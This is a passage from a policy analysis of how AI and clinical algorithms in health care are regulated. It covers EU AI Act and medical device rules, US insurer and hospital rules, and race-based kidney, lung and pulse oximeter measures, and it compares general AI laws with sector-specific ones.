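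Software in class IIa or above needs an assessment by a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has approved to check products. This requirement also makes the sepsis alarm high-risk under the EU AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the same to be true of the vast majority of AI medical devices. Lawmakers kept this classification in 2026, after a dispute over whether device law alone should govern these devices.

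The maker should not need two separate assessments, because under Article 43(3) of the AI Act the notified body checks the Act's requirements as part of the device assessment. MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance from the EU's device regulators and its AI Board, confirms this approach, and the maker can keep a single technical file. For a sepsis alarm, the notified body would check the clinical evidence required by the MDR and compliance with the Act's requirements on bias in training data, automatic logs and human oversight. Changes that the maker planned and the notified body assessed at the start do not require a new assessment under the Act, which is similar to how a US change control plan works.

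It is doubtful whether the system will be ready when the Act's duties for devices begin in August 2028. Notified bodies may need a new designation to check AI requirements. Team-NB, their European association, thinks applications might not open until early 2027, which would leave less than two years to approve the notified bodies and then assess the devices. It also expects late technical standards to make each assessment more complex. Its members have an interest in an easier approval process, but they also know how long assessments take. If too few notified bodies are ready, a hospital could have to keep using an older sepsis alarm for longer while a better one awaits assessment.

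### Voluntary guidance for hospitals

Neither the FDA nor a notified body watches how a particular ward uses an alarm. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on this with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It recommends seven things:

- a policy and named people responsible for AI;
- privacy protection, and openness with patients about the use of AI;
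- data security;
- continuing checks on quality;
- confidential reporting of AI safety incidents;
- assessment of risks and bias;
- staff training.

A hospital following the guidance would test a sepsis alarm on its own patients before switching it on, then track missed cases and false alarms. The hospital could report a dangerous failure anonymously so that other hospitals could look for the same fault.

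The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals can ignore it without losing their accreditation. But the Joint Commission has more influence than most organisations that publish voluntary frameworks, because many hospitals use its accreditation to qualify for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. If the recommendations became accreditation standards, few hospitals could ignore them. Until then, the hospitals most likely to follow them are probably those that already have the staff to do so.

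### When an insurer uses AI

A patient who survives sepsis may need weeks of rehabilitation, and an insurer may use AI to help decide whether to pay. Several states limit this:

- In California, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. An AI tool must consider the patient's own circumstances and may not rely only on data about groups.
- Texas does not allow automated systems to make such a denial, even in part.
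- In Arizona, a medical director must personally review each denial and use independent judgement.

These laws make a named professional accountable, but they cannot guarantee a careful review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer system flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical costs directly, and those plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

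Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI to review requests for certain treatments in six states. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The problems included late decisions and denials that appeared to be wrong.

Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. Human review can thus change many decisions, though the AI was not necessarily wrong in all of those cases, because it may have passed uncertain ones to a person. The vendors, however, have an incentive to favor denials, since part of their pay comes from the money that denials save.

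### The rules by pillar

| Rule | Accountability | Transparency | Fairness | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA controls for sepsis tools | Maker monitors performance after sale | Test results on the label | Results for demographic groups | Separate law on connected devices |
| Section 1557 regulation | Hospital or insurer answers for its use of a tool | None | Find tools with protected inputs and reduce the risk | None |
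| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Supplier manages risks | 31 source attributes | Supplier describes its approach | Part of risk management |
| MDR with the AI Act, from August 2028 | Notified body checks the maker | Instructions and technical file | Checks for biased data | Required by both laws |
| Joint Commission guidance (voluntary) | Named people in charge | Patients told about AI | Bias assessment | Data protection |
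| State insurance laws | A clinician makes each denial | Varies by state | Explicit in some states, such as California | Mostly left to privacy law |

After HTI-1's duties end, no federal rule will require the supplier of an exempt prediction tool to tell hospitals how the tool performs for different groups. Hospitals will still be responsible for avoiding discrimination when they use it.

### Tools that fall through

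Hospitals sometimes build their own sepsis models. The FDA's rules mainly cover companies that market devices, and the agency has not generally required a hospital to seek clearance for a model it uses only on its own patients. The anti-discrimination regulation still applies, and a veterans' hospital would also have to follow the federal safeguards for high-impact AI.

In the EU, a hospital may make a medical device, including an AI model, for its own use if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It has to document the device and run a quality management system, but no notified body checks the result. An AI model made this way therefore does not become high-risk through device law. It could still be high-risk if the hospital uses it for emergency triage, which the AI Act lists separately. An in-house model may suit local patients better than a commercial one, but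 the people who judge its performance often work for the hospital that paid for it.

Administrative scores are a larger gap. The 2016 law that exempts reviewable decision support also exempts software for running a health care facility. The law's examples include analysing past insurance claims to predict future use of care, and managing the health of whole populations. These closely match what the cost-based algorithm did, so the FDA would have had little basis for reviewing it, even though it affected who received extra care.

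The anti-discrimination regulation can cover such a score when staff use it to make clinical decisions. It does not cover purely administrative tasks such as billing and scheduling, even though these can affect care. For example, software that double-books the slots of patients predicted to miss appointments could leave people with unreliable transport waiting longest.

The exemption for decision support covers only software used by health professionals, so an app that diagnoses patients directly is normally a device. General chatbots can still avoid regulation as devices because that status depends on what the maker intends. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That month the FDA also renewed its policy of not regulating low-risk products for general wellness, as ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance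 on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* describes.

Someone at home with a fever, a racing heart and sudden confusion may have sepsis, and may well ask a chatbot what to do. If the chatbot advises rest, no special controls will have required its maker to test that answer, report results by race or monitor what happened next. The privacy law HIPAA may not protect the conversation either, because it covers health providers, insurers and their contractors but generally not a technology company that a patient chooses to use. Since January 2026, California has banned AI products from implying that they are licensed health professionals. The ban may make some users more cautious, but it does not require the products to give correct advice.

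## Effects on racial disparities in health care

The strongest evidence that a rule can undo some of the harm from a biased score comes from kidney transplants, although the score did not involve AI. For about two decades, US laboratories used formulas that rated a Black patient's kidneys as healthier than those of a non-Black patient with the same blood test result, age and sex. The national transplant network banned these formulas for its purposes in 2022, then ordered hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost.

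### How the kidney formula delayed transplants

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly takes hours, so laboratories usually calculate an estimate (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Early studies found higher creatinine in Black participants, and researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) begins its history of the formulas with one from 1999 that raised every Black patient's result by 21%. A later version raised it by 16%.

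The increase mattered because the transplant list has a fixed threshold. Patients start to earn waiting time when their eGFR falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis, and waiting time largely determines who gets the next suitable kidney. Under the later formula:

eGFR for a Black patient = 1.16 × eGFR for anyone else with the same creatinine, age and sex

A Black patient therefore reached 20 only when the formula would have given an otherwise identical non-Black patient 17.2 (20 ÷ 1.16). If kidney function fell by a hypothetical 1.5 units a year, the Black patient would qualify nearly two years later.

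Real patients' records give a similar figure. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) followed 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and calculated their eGFR with and without the multiplier. The estimated median time for eGFR to fall below 20 was 13.9 years with the multiplier and 12.0 years without it.

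Some of these patients had also had their GFR measured directly. Among those with a measured GFR between 20 and 25, estimates that used the race multiplier were too high by 5.1 units on average, while estimates without it were off by 1.3 units. Removing race therefore made the estimate more accurate in the range that determined who could join the queue.

### The new formula and the order to restore waiting time

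In September 2021 a task force of two kidney organisations recommended a new formula that uses only creatinine, age and sex. The task force had considered 26 approaches over ten months, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021). However, the review *CYSTATIN C* reports that the new formula tends to underestimate kidney function slightly in Black people and overestimate it slightly in everyone else, for whom the old formula was more accurate. Some non-Black patients may now qualify a little later.

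The task force also recommended wider use of a second blood test, for cystatin C, to confirm results. That test needs no adjustment for race, but in the patients Zelnick and colleagues studied, a formula based on cystatin C alone overestimated kidney function by 5.6 units on average, which was worse than the race-based formula.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US transplant list, banned race-based calculations from July 2022. The ban protected future patients, but people already on the list still had start dates that were too late. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* describes the network's answer, an order that took effect on 5 January 2023. By 3 January 2024, every kidney transplant programme had to:

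- tell all its candidates about the change;
- search the records of its Black candidates for evidence that they should have qualified earlier;
- apply to the network to correct their start dates.

If a Black patient's laboratory report from March 2018 listed an eGFR of 21 for Black patients and 18 for others, the patient's waiting time would now start that month. Such evidence was often already on file because laboratories typically printed both values, a kidney specialist told HCPLive.

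Programmes had to certify that they had complied with the order, and OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* warns that the network would refer those that had not complied to its standards committee. Halfway through the year, 6,103 corrections were complete, but only 12 of 232 programmes had certified compliance, according to OPTN.

### Who got time back

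Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates gained a median of 1.7 years, according to a national study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues reported by HealthDay (2026). They gained 51,061 years in total, an average of 2.4 years each, so some patients gained far more than the median.

Many other candidates gained no waiting time. Obayemi and colleagues examined 274 Black candidates at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago whom the network had identified for review. Of these, 109 regained between one month and 21 years. The hospital could not find a suitable laboratory result for another 104. The rest had received a transplant, left the list or died before the hospital assessed them.

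Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher, found that 32% of Black candidates' listings nationally received a correction in about the first year, with wide variation between hospitals. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports Schold's explanation that some hospitals may have searched harder for old test results, and that patients with better access to care probably had more of them to find. The order to correct a bad calculation could not help patients whose doctors had never tested them, such as someone who first learned of kidney failure in an emergency room.

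The network tightened its rules in response to uneven practice. Since September 2025, OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) has required each programme to have a written procedure listing where it will look for old results. Each programme must also tell every candidate whether they qualify. Transplant professionals objected to the work of contacting people who had joined the list as far back as January 2024. The network's minority affairs committee kept that requirement but decided against a standard list of places to search (Poff, 2025). A hospital that searches only its own records can therefore still miss results from an outside laboratory.

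### Whether more Black patients received kidneys

Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates after the order with the trend before it, using data on 181,314 candidates. The order was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Among other candidates, the change was 0.6 per 1,000 and not statistically significant. Because the order applied only to Black candidates, the difference is good evidence that it increased their transplant rate.

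Rates then declined by 0.1 transplants per 1,000 listings a month. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund attributes the levelling-off to the policy being a one-time correction that left little more to correct. That may be part of the explanation, but the rate fell at the same pace for other candidates, so something that affected everyone probably contributed too.

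Garimella also stresses that the gain did not harm other patients. This is less certain, because donated kidneys are scarce and moving one person up a queue moves others down. About 31% of the candidates were Black, so if the number of kidneys had stayed fixed, 5.3 extra transplants per 1,000 Black candidates would have meant about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 other candidates. The study found no such fall, perhaps because the total number of transplants was growing.

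In the network's *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, Li (2024) compared people who joined the list in the year before the July 2022 ban with those who joined in the year after. This before-and-after comparison can mislead because the second period overlaps with the order to restore waiting time.

| Chance of a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
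|---|---|---|---|
| Black candidates | 23.7% | 26.9% | +3.2 |
| White candidates | 20.6% | 21.8% | +1.2 |
| Hispanic candidates | 23.0% | 23.9% | +0.9 |
| Asian candidates | 18.0% | 21.3% | +3.3 |

Asian candidates, whom neither policy was meant to help, gained as much as Black candidates. Deaths on the waiting list also fell in every group. The new formula's effect is clearer in how Black candidates qualified. The share who earned waiting time through dialysis fell from 63% to 52%, as more qualified on a blood test, and the share of Black recipients who got a kidney before needing dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15%.

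Black candidates in the table may get a kidney soon after listing because they have already waited for years. More than 70% of them joined the list after starting dialysis, and their waiting time counts from the day dialysis began. The table is therefore not evidence that they were never at a disadvantage. Over a longer period, the gap reverses. *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise along the continuum of transplant*, a national study that also counts kidneys from living donors, found that 76% of white candidates received a transplant within five years of listing, compared with 58% of Black candidates. The corrected formula removed one cause of a much larger disparity.

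### Lung tests: a correction with winners and losers

*From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) reports that doctors have revised at least eight clinical formulas since 2020 to remove race. Lung tests have been among the hardest to change. In these tests, a patient blows into a machine, and software compares the volume of air with the volume expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations also used race and set lower expected volumes for Black patients. Newer equations use the same standard for patients of all races.

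*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that switching to a race-neutral equation increased the number of Black people with signs of restricted lungs by nearly 40%. As a hypothetical example, suppose a Black patient breathes out 3.4 litres. If the old equation predicts 4.0 litres and the new one predicts 4.4, the patient's result falls from 85% of normal to 77%. With a cutoff of 80%, the patient would be reclassified from healthy to impaired. Results for White patients tend to move in the other direction, because the new equation predicts lower volumes for them than the old one did.

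Whether this helps depends on how the result is used. A diagnosis of impairment can bring treatment or disability payments, but it can also disqualify someone from a job. Managed Healthcare Executive reports projections that, if the whole country switched, disability payments to Black veterans would rise by $1.1 billion a year, while payments to white veterans would fall by $524 million. Another 754,000 Black people are projected to fail the lung standard for firefighting, although most would never apply for such a job.

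A more serious risk is that lower lung test results may deter surgeons from operating on patients with cancer. Surgeons use these tests to judge whether a patient could cope with losing part of a lung. The Department of Veterans Affairs adopted the new kidney formula quickly in 2021 but paused the change to lung tests because of its possible effects on cancer surgery and disability payments.

There is also no agreed way to tell which lung equation is right. Researchers could check kidney formulas against a direct measurement of GFR, but lung equations define what counts as normal, and no separate test can settle that. The researchers who made the national projections found that the old and new equations predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, a 2025 single-centre study that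 Vyas co-wrote, offers some support for the new equations. Black patients whom only the new equation rated abnormal later lost lung function much like those whom both equations rated abnormal.

Vyas and Levy argue that hospitals should switch now because the old equations delay diagnosis. They say hospitals should treat any fall in cancer surgery as a sign of having explained the change badly. The evidence on diagnosis is a good reason to switch, but a patient who misses a curative operation is harmed no matter who is at fault. Hospitals that switch should therefore track how often surgeons operate on Black patients and review refusals to operate that are based on the new number.

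No one has required laboratories to adopt the new lung-function equations, which the American Thoracic Society can only recommend. In a survey that Vyas and Levy describe, about half of 66 clinicians said their laboratories had adopted them, but the true share may be lower because the sample was mostly academic. According to Mass General Brigham, Khazanchi and other researchers have called for a remedy for people whose lung disability the old equations underestimated, but no national body has ordered one like the kidney correction.

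### Pulse oximeters: clear harm and slow regulation

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much light passes through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, so the device can read too high in people with dark skin. A blood sample from an artery gives the true level, so the device's readings are easy to check, unlike the results of a lung equation.

In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings with blood samples from patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. When the oximeter showed a reassuring oxygen level of 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed a dangerously low level, below 88%, in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In 2022, Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues found that inaccurate readings had probably delayed doctors in recognizing that Black and Hispanic patients with Covid-19 needed treatment.

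Researchers in San Francisco had already reported in 2005 that several oximeters read too high in people with dark skin. Yet the FDA's 2013 guidance advised manufacturers to test an oximeter on at least ten people, of whom only two needed to have dark skin, too few to show reliably whether the device works for dark-skinned people in general.

The FDA warned the public about the problem in February 2021 and held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025, more than four years after the Michigan study, it published draft guidance that recommended testing oximeters on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. FDA guidance is not binding even when final, but manufacturers usually follow it to get their products cleared. New testing guidance also does not remove older oximeters from hospitals.

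Oximeter errors can also affect AI tools, because many hospital prediction tools use oxygen readings. If the reading is too high for a Black patient, a sepsis alarm could underestimate the patient's risk even if its developer has removed race from the model.

### How many hospitals test their models

Hospitals can look for such errors themselves, but many do not. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 US hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reports. Testing was more common in hospitals that had high profit margins, built their own models or belonged to a larger health system.

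ASTP (2025), the federal health technology office that includes ONC, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Among them, 82% had evaluated models for accuracy and 74% for bias, according to HIT Consultant. The rise in bias evaluation from the 44% reported by Nong and colleagues may partly reflect different questions, since they counted only tests on a hospital's own data. The 74% could also include hospitals that checked only one model in ten, and ASTP found that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models.

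A hospital's resources affect whether it uses AI and whether it tests the models it uses. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. An independent hospital that buys its first model may have nobody who can test it, and its patients may differ from those the developer tested it on.

Neither survey shows what hospitals did after finding bias or how well they tested for it. If a hospital had compared predicted with actual costs to test the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, it would have reported that the algorithm was unbiased.

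### Whether the wider rules have changed outcomes

There is little evidence yet that Section 1557, the anti-discrimination rule for hospitals, has narrowed any gap in care. Hospitals have had to look for risky decision tools only since May 2025, and they do not have to publish what they find. Repeating the surveys from 2023 and 2024 could show whether testing has increased, but researchers would need patients' records to find out whether treatment has become more equal.

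There is also little evidence on whether device review affects racial disparities. Few studies of FDA-authorised AI devices measure patient outcomes, let alone outcomes by race. Pulse oximeters are a discouraging precedent because their racial bias went uncorrected for years while they had FDA clearance for hospital use.

### What made the kidney correction possible

The kidney case differed from the others in ways that had little to do with how complex the technology was.

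| | Known cause | Measurable harm | Body that could order a correction | Data to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney formula | A race multiplier | Lost waiting time | Transplant network, which did so | Old laboratory reports and a national registry |
| Lung equations | Different norms by race | Disputed, and varies with the use | No single body | Test records, but no agreed true value |
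| Pulse oximeters | Skin pigment | Low oxygen that staff miss | FDA, which chose warnings and guidance | Blood samples, but hospitals rarely record skin tone |
| Cost-based hospital algorithm | Cost as a proxy for need | Sicker patients left out | None stepped in; the company cooperated | Patients' records, including race |

One success is too few to prove that all four conditions are necessary. But the cost-based algorithm suggests that the power to order a correction matters even when the cause and the harm are clear. Its maker reduced the bias in the scores voluntarily, but companies with similar products could keep predicting cost, and no one was required to find the patients who had missed out on a nurse's help.

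Keeping the necessary data may be the hardest condition for AI to meet. Hospitals could correct a patient's place on the waiting list because the old formula was public and the old blood results still existed. They also needed to know which patients were Black, so deleting race from the records would have made the remedy impossible. To correct a machine-learning score in the same way, a hospital would need the version of the model in use at the time and the data it received about each patient. One patient in Chicago regained 21 years of waiting time, but the EU AI Act lets some deployers delete their logs after six months.

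## General rules or sector rules

The kidney correction came from a network that deals only with organ transplants and already had the power to set rules for them. The cost-based hospital algorithm had no such overseer, because US law treats such software as administrative. The transplant case supports sector rules, which apply to one field and draw on its specialists, while the hospital case supports general rules, which apply to AI in every field and so leave fewer gaps.

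### The case for general rules

General rules can give people the same protection wherever a system affects them. Suppose a company sells the same ranking program to a hospital, an employer and a probation office. Under sector rules, the hospital might receive test results for each ethnic group, the employer might have to pay for an audit, and the probation office might get nothing. People would have different rights for reasons unrelated to how much the program could harm them.

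General rules also cover systems that no sector regulator considers its responsibility. The FDA can regulate an algorithm only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. The EU AI Act could cover the cost-based algorithm in a public hospital whether or not it is a device, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about who is eligible for health care.

General-purpose AI strengthens the argument for general rules. The same chatbot can summarise a police interview, draft a hospital discharge letter and screen job applicants. A general regulator can ask the developer once how it trained and tested the model, whereas sector regulators would each have to ask, and many would lack the staff to judge the answer.

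Critics usually complain that general rules are vague, but precise ones can be worse. Suppose a law required every high-risk system to classify at least 90% of people correctly. On a ward where 3% of patients have sepsis, an alarm that never sounds would pass, because it classifies 97% of patients correctly, even though it is useless. If 40% of released defendants are arrested again, a pretrial risk score that flags nobody is correct for 60% of them. A much better score could still fall well short of 90%, and the law would then reject it even though it might help.

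In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects that the EU's technical standards have to work for fields as different as health care, law enforcement and education. Raposo thinks a standard that suits one field may mean almost nothing in another. Delaying the AI Act's duties does not solve this problem. Raposo also argues that complicated, uncertain rules favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time.

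### The case for sector rules

Specialist regulators can write tests that fit the decision a tool informs. The FDA's controls for sepsis tools require results from patients similar to those the tool is intended for, and evidence that staff can interpret its output, whereas the AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy. A manufacturer can plan a study around the FDA's wording, and an inspector can check whether it was done.

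Some fields also have an approval system that companies and hospitals already use. Olbrechts (2026), in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already prove that it works clinically and monitor it after sale. Olbrechts, a director at MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, argues that a separate AI procedure would repeat this work without making patients safer. The risk from the AI in a glucose monitor is also hard to separate from the risk of the monitor as a whole.

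Sector rules leave gaps because legislators usually drew the boundaries between fields before AI existed. Sector regulators are also more prone to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, because they meet the same companies regularly and rely on them for technical knowledge. In the EU, manufacturers pay the notified bodies that assess their medical devices.

In policing, the people who write the rules for a technology may also be its users. British police chiefs, for example, abandoned a stricter facial recognition threshold that reduced racial bias, because forces were getting fewer leads. They understood the technology's practical effects better than a general AI regulator would have, but they also had more reason to want the old threshold back.

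### Sections A and B of the AI Act

The EU spent much of 2026 arguing over whether general or sector rules should govern medical devices. The dispute concerns Annex I of the AI Act, which divides product safety laws into two groups.

Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts. If a product under one of these laws contains high-risk AI, its maker must follow both the product law and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

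Section B includes the laws on aircraft and cars. AI in these products can still be classified as high-risk, but the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to it directly. The maker has to meet them only when the EU writes matching requirements into the law for that product. Moving a law from Section A to Section B therefore replaces general rules with sector rules that the EU still has to write.

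### The 2026 dispute over medical devices

The European Commission backed both designs within about a month. In November 2025 it proposed the changes that became the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act. That proposal kept medical devices in Section A and delayed the duties that apply to them, as MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) explains. In December the Commission proposed a separate reform of medical device law, which would move the devices to Section B.

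The European Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to use the AI Act amendment to move medical devices out of Section A, according to Medical Device Network. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep them there, and its position prevailed in the deal that negotiators reached on 7 May.

MedTech Europe argued for a single route to market under device law. It thought that adding the AI Act's duties would increase paperwork and delay new treatments without improving safety. BVMed's *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), from the German device industry, added that national authorities, approved assessors and technical standards for the AI Act were not ready.

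The industry has a point about readiness, but it overstates the duplication. CPME's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), a joint letter from European organisations of doctors, hospitals, pharmacists and consumers, notes that the AI Act already lets manufacturers keep a single technical file, sign a single declaration of conformity and report health-related incidents through the existing device system. The maker of the pathology software would therefore face one longer assessment, with extra questions on matters such as bias in the training data.

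The letter's signatories argue that device law was not designed for AI and has no comparable safeguards on training data, automation bias or fundamental rights. One signatory is HOPE, the European federation of hospitals. Hospitals would have fewer duties if devices left the AI Act, so their support for keeping the Act's rules is more persuasive than support from a group that has no duties under them.

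The two laws differ most in the duties they place on hospitals. The German Medical Association (2026) points out that EU device law does not use the concept of a deployer. Under the AI Act, a hospital with a high-risk sepsis alarm will have to choose competent staff to oversee it, keep its logs and stop using it if it seems dangerous. Moving devices to Section B would remove those duties at EU level. Germany and some other countries have their own rules for hospitals that operate devices, but a patient's protection would then depend on which country the hospital is in.

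After a move to Section B, AI devices would be fully subject to the AI Act's relevant requirements only once the EU had copied those requirements into device law. Olbrechts maintains that the devices would remain "fully subject" to them, but accepts that for a time neither set of rules might clearly apply. Olbrechts wants the Commission to write specific requirements quickly, with firm dates.

### What the EU decided

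The EU moved machinery to Section B but kept medical devices in Section A. Its official reason for moving machinery was the risk of overlap between the AI Act and machinery law, and the device industry had made the same argument about its own rules. MedTech Europe attributes the different outcomes to sustained pressure from Germany on behalf of industrial AI. MedTech Europe was on the losing side, so its account may be biased, but the EU's published reasons do not explain why overlap justified moving factory robots and not glucose monitors.

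*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out the conditions of the move. Under the new text, the Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law and ensure that they reflect those in the AI Act. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duties for other products begin. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can show compliance by following the AI Act's standards.

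The European Union added a narrower way to reduce duplication for products that stay in Section A. The Commission can limit particular AI Act duties where product law gives equivalent or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this covers.

Device law already requires the sepsis alarm's manufacturer to analyse clinical hazards, so the Commission might excuse the manufacturer from repeating that part of the AI Act's risk management. It would be harder to excuse the manufacturer from checking training data for bias unless device law required a similar check. The Commission's power to grant exemptions covers duties on, for example, data, accuracy and quality management, but not the deployer's duties, so a hospital would still have to oversee the alarm.

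The proposed device reform is much looser than either arrangement.

| | Medical devices now | Machinery | Medical devices under the proposed reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly? | Yes, from August 2028 | No | No |
| What must the Commission do? | Specify where device law is equivalent | Add requirements that reflect the AI Act's | "Take into account" the AI Act's requirements if it adds rules |
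| Deadline for the Commission | August 2027 | August 2028 | None in the proposed clauses |
| Deployer's duties | Stay in the AI Act | Not among those it must carry over | None in EU device law |

The Commission could take a requirement into account and then leave it out, so the German Medical Association wants the law to say that the Commission must "include" the requirements, along with human oversight and the duties of deployers. If the EU moves devices to Section B, the association wants it to wait until the replacement rules are in force.

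### Where the medical device reform stands

The deal on the AI Act did not end the dispute, because the Commission's December 2025 proposal was still before Parliament and the Council. MedTech Europe called the proposal "the critical vehicle" for getting what the industry had failed to win in May. The CPME letter objected to reopening a question that lawmakers had just settled, and noted that a draft opinion from Parliament's consumer protection committee rejected the move.

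TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, has also campaigned against it. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned on 30 September of a "sector exit", in which medical devices would leave the AI Act under cover of a reform about something else. Some of the association's members earn money by checking devices, so they would gain from stricter rules. The warning about the process is still fair, because the clause is a small part of a long proposal on approval costs and paperwork.

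Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reported that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. TÜV-Verband warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the exemptions are still possible. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a final text, and the Council opposed such exemptions in May.

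Taking medical devices out of the AI Act might not exempt all of them. *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), from the German digital industry group Bitkom, supports the move but warns that some AI devices could still be high-risk because of how people use them. Emergency triage software is an example, since the Act lists that use separately. Bitkom wants lawmakers to exempt these devices too. If they refuse, the Act's duties would still apply to triage tools but not to tools that read scans.

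The reform would also weaken a remedy for injured patients. Device law now requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover to pay compensation, and the Commission wants to remove that requirement. The German Medical Association cites the scandal over faulty breast implants from the French company PIP. French law required insurance, so women injured in France received compensation, but the policy did not cover women elsewhere. The association argues that if regulators check devices less before sale, patients need stronger rights afterwards.

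### The UK: shared principles for existing regulators

In 2023 the UK government chose not to pass a general AI law. It gave existing regulators five shared principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions. Each regulator interprets them for its own field, using the powers it already has. For example, the medicines and devices regulator covers diagnostic software, and the data protection regulator covers personal data in any field.

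This lets regulators write precise guidance and avoids a second approval process. However, the principles are not law, so a patient or defendant cannot sue someone for ignoring them. They also give regulators no new powers. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned that large parts of the economy had no regulator able to apply the principles properly, and described oversight of policing as uneven.

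In Britain, a company that sells AI to read medical scans answers to a regulator that can take the product off the market, but no regulator had to approve the facial recognition software that police used to search their national database. The government has in effect admitted that shared principles were not enough by planning a watchdog for facial recognition, which would fill part of this gap.

### Colorado's general law

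In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI. It covered important decisions in eight areas, including jobs, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to complete impact assessments, tell people about the system and, where feasible, offer human review of unfavourable decisions.

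The law left room for sector rules by exempting many systems that a federal agency such as the FDA had approved. But its list of decisions did not mention bail, sentencing or policing, so a general law, like a sector law, can miss a field.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. Technology companies objected to its cost and to uncertainty about what counted as reasonable care. In 2025 the legislature delayed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the law with a narrower one, due to start in January 2027, so the original duties never applied.

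The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the compulsory impact assessments. It focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones, and letting people correct wrong data and ask for a human review. These rights help people who know that something went wrong, but they do less about bias that only appears when someone compares thousands of decisions, which the impact assessments could have checked for.

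Texas has a general law too, in force since January 2026. It bans several uses of AI, such as social scoring by government, but its ban on discrimination covers only AI developed or used with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal effects alone do not prove that intent. The hospital algorithm would probably not have broken this ban, because its maker chose cost as the label out of convenience.

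State sector laws have generally required less than general laws, and they have survived. California requires a qualified professional to make the decision to deny care, and Utah requires police to disclose when AI wrote a report. Each rule affects only a few kinds of organisation, whereas a general law gives every industry a reason to oppose it at once. Sector laws are therefore easier to pass, but a state that relies on them protects only the people whose problems legislators have already noticed.

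### Federal efforts to override state laws

The US technology industry's main complaint is that 50 states could produce 50 sets of AI rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI laws. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill.

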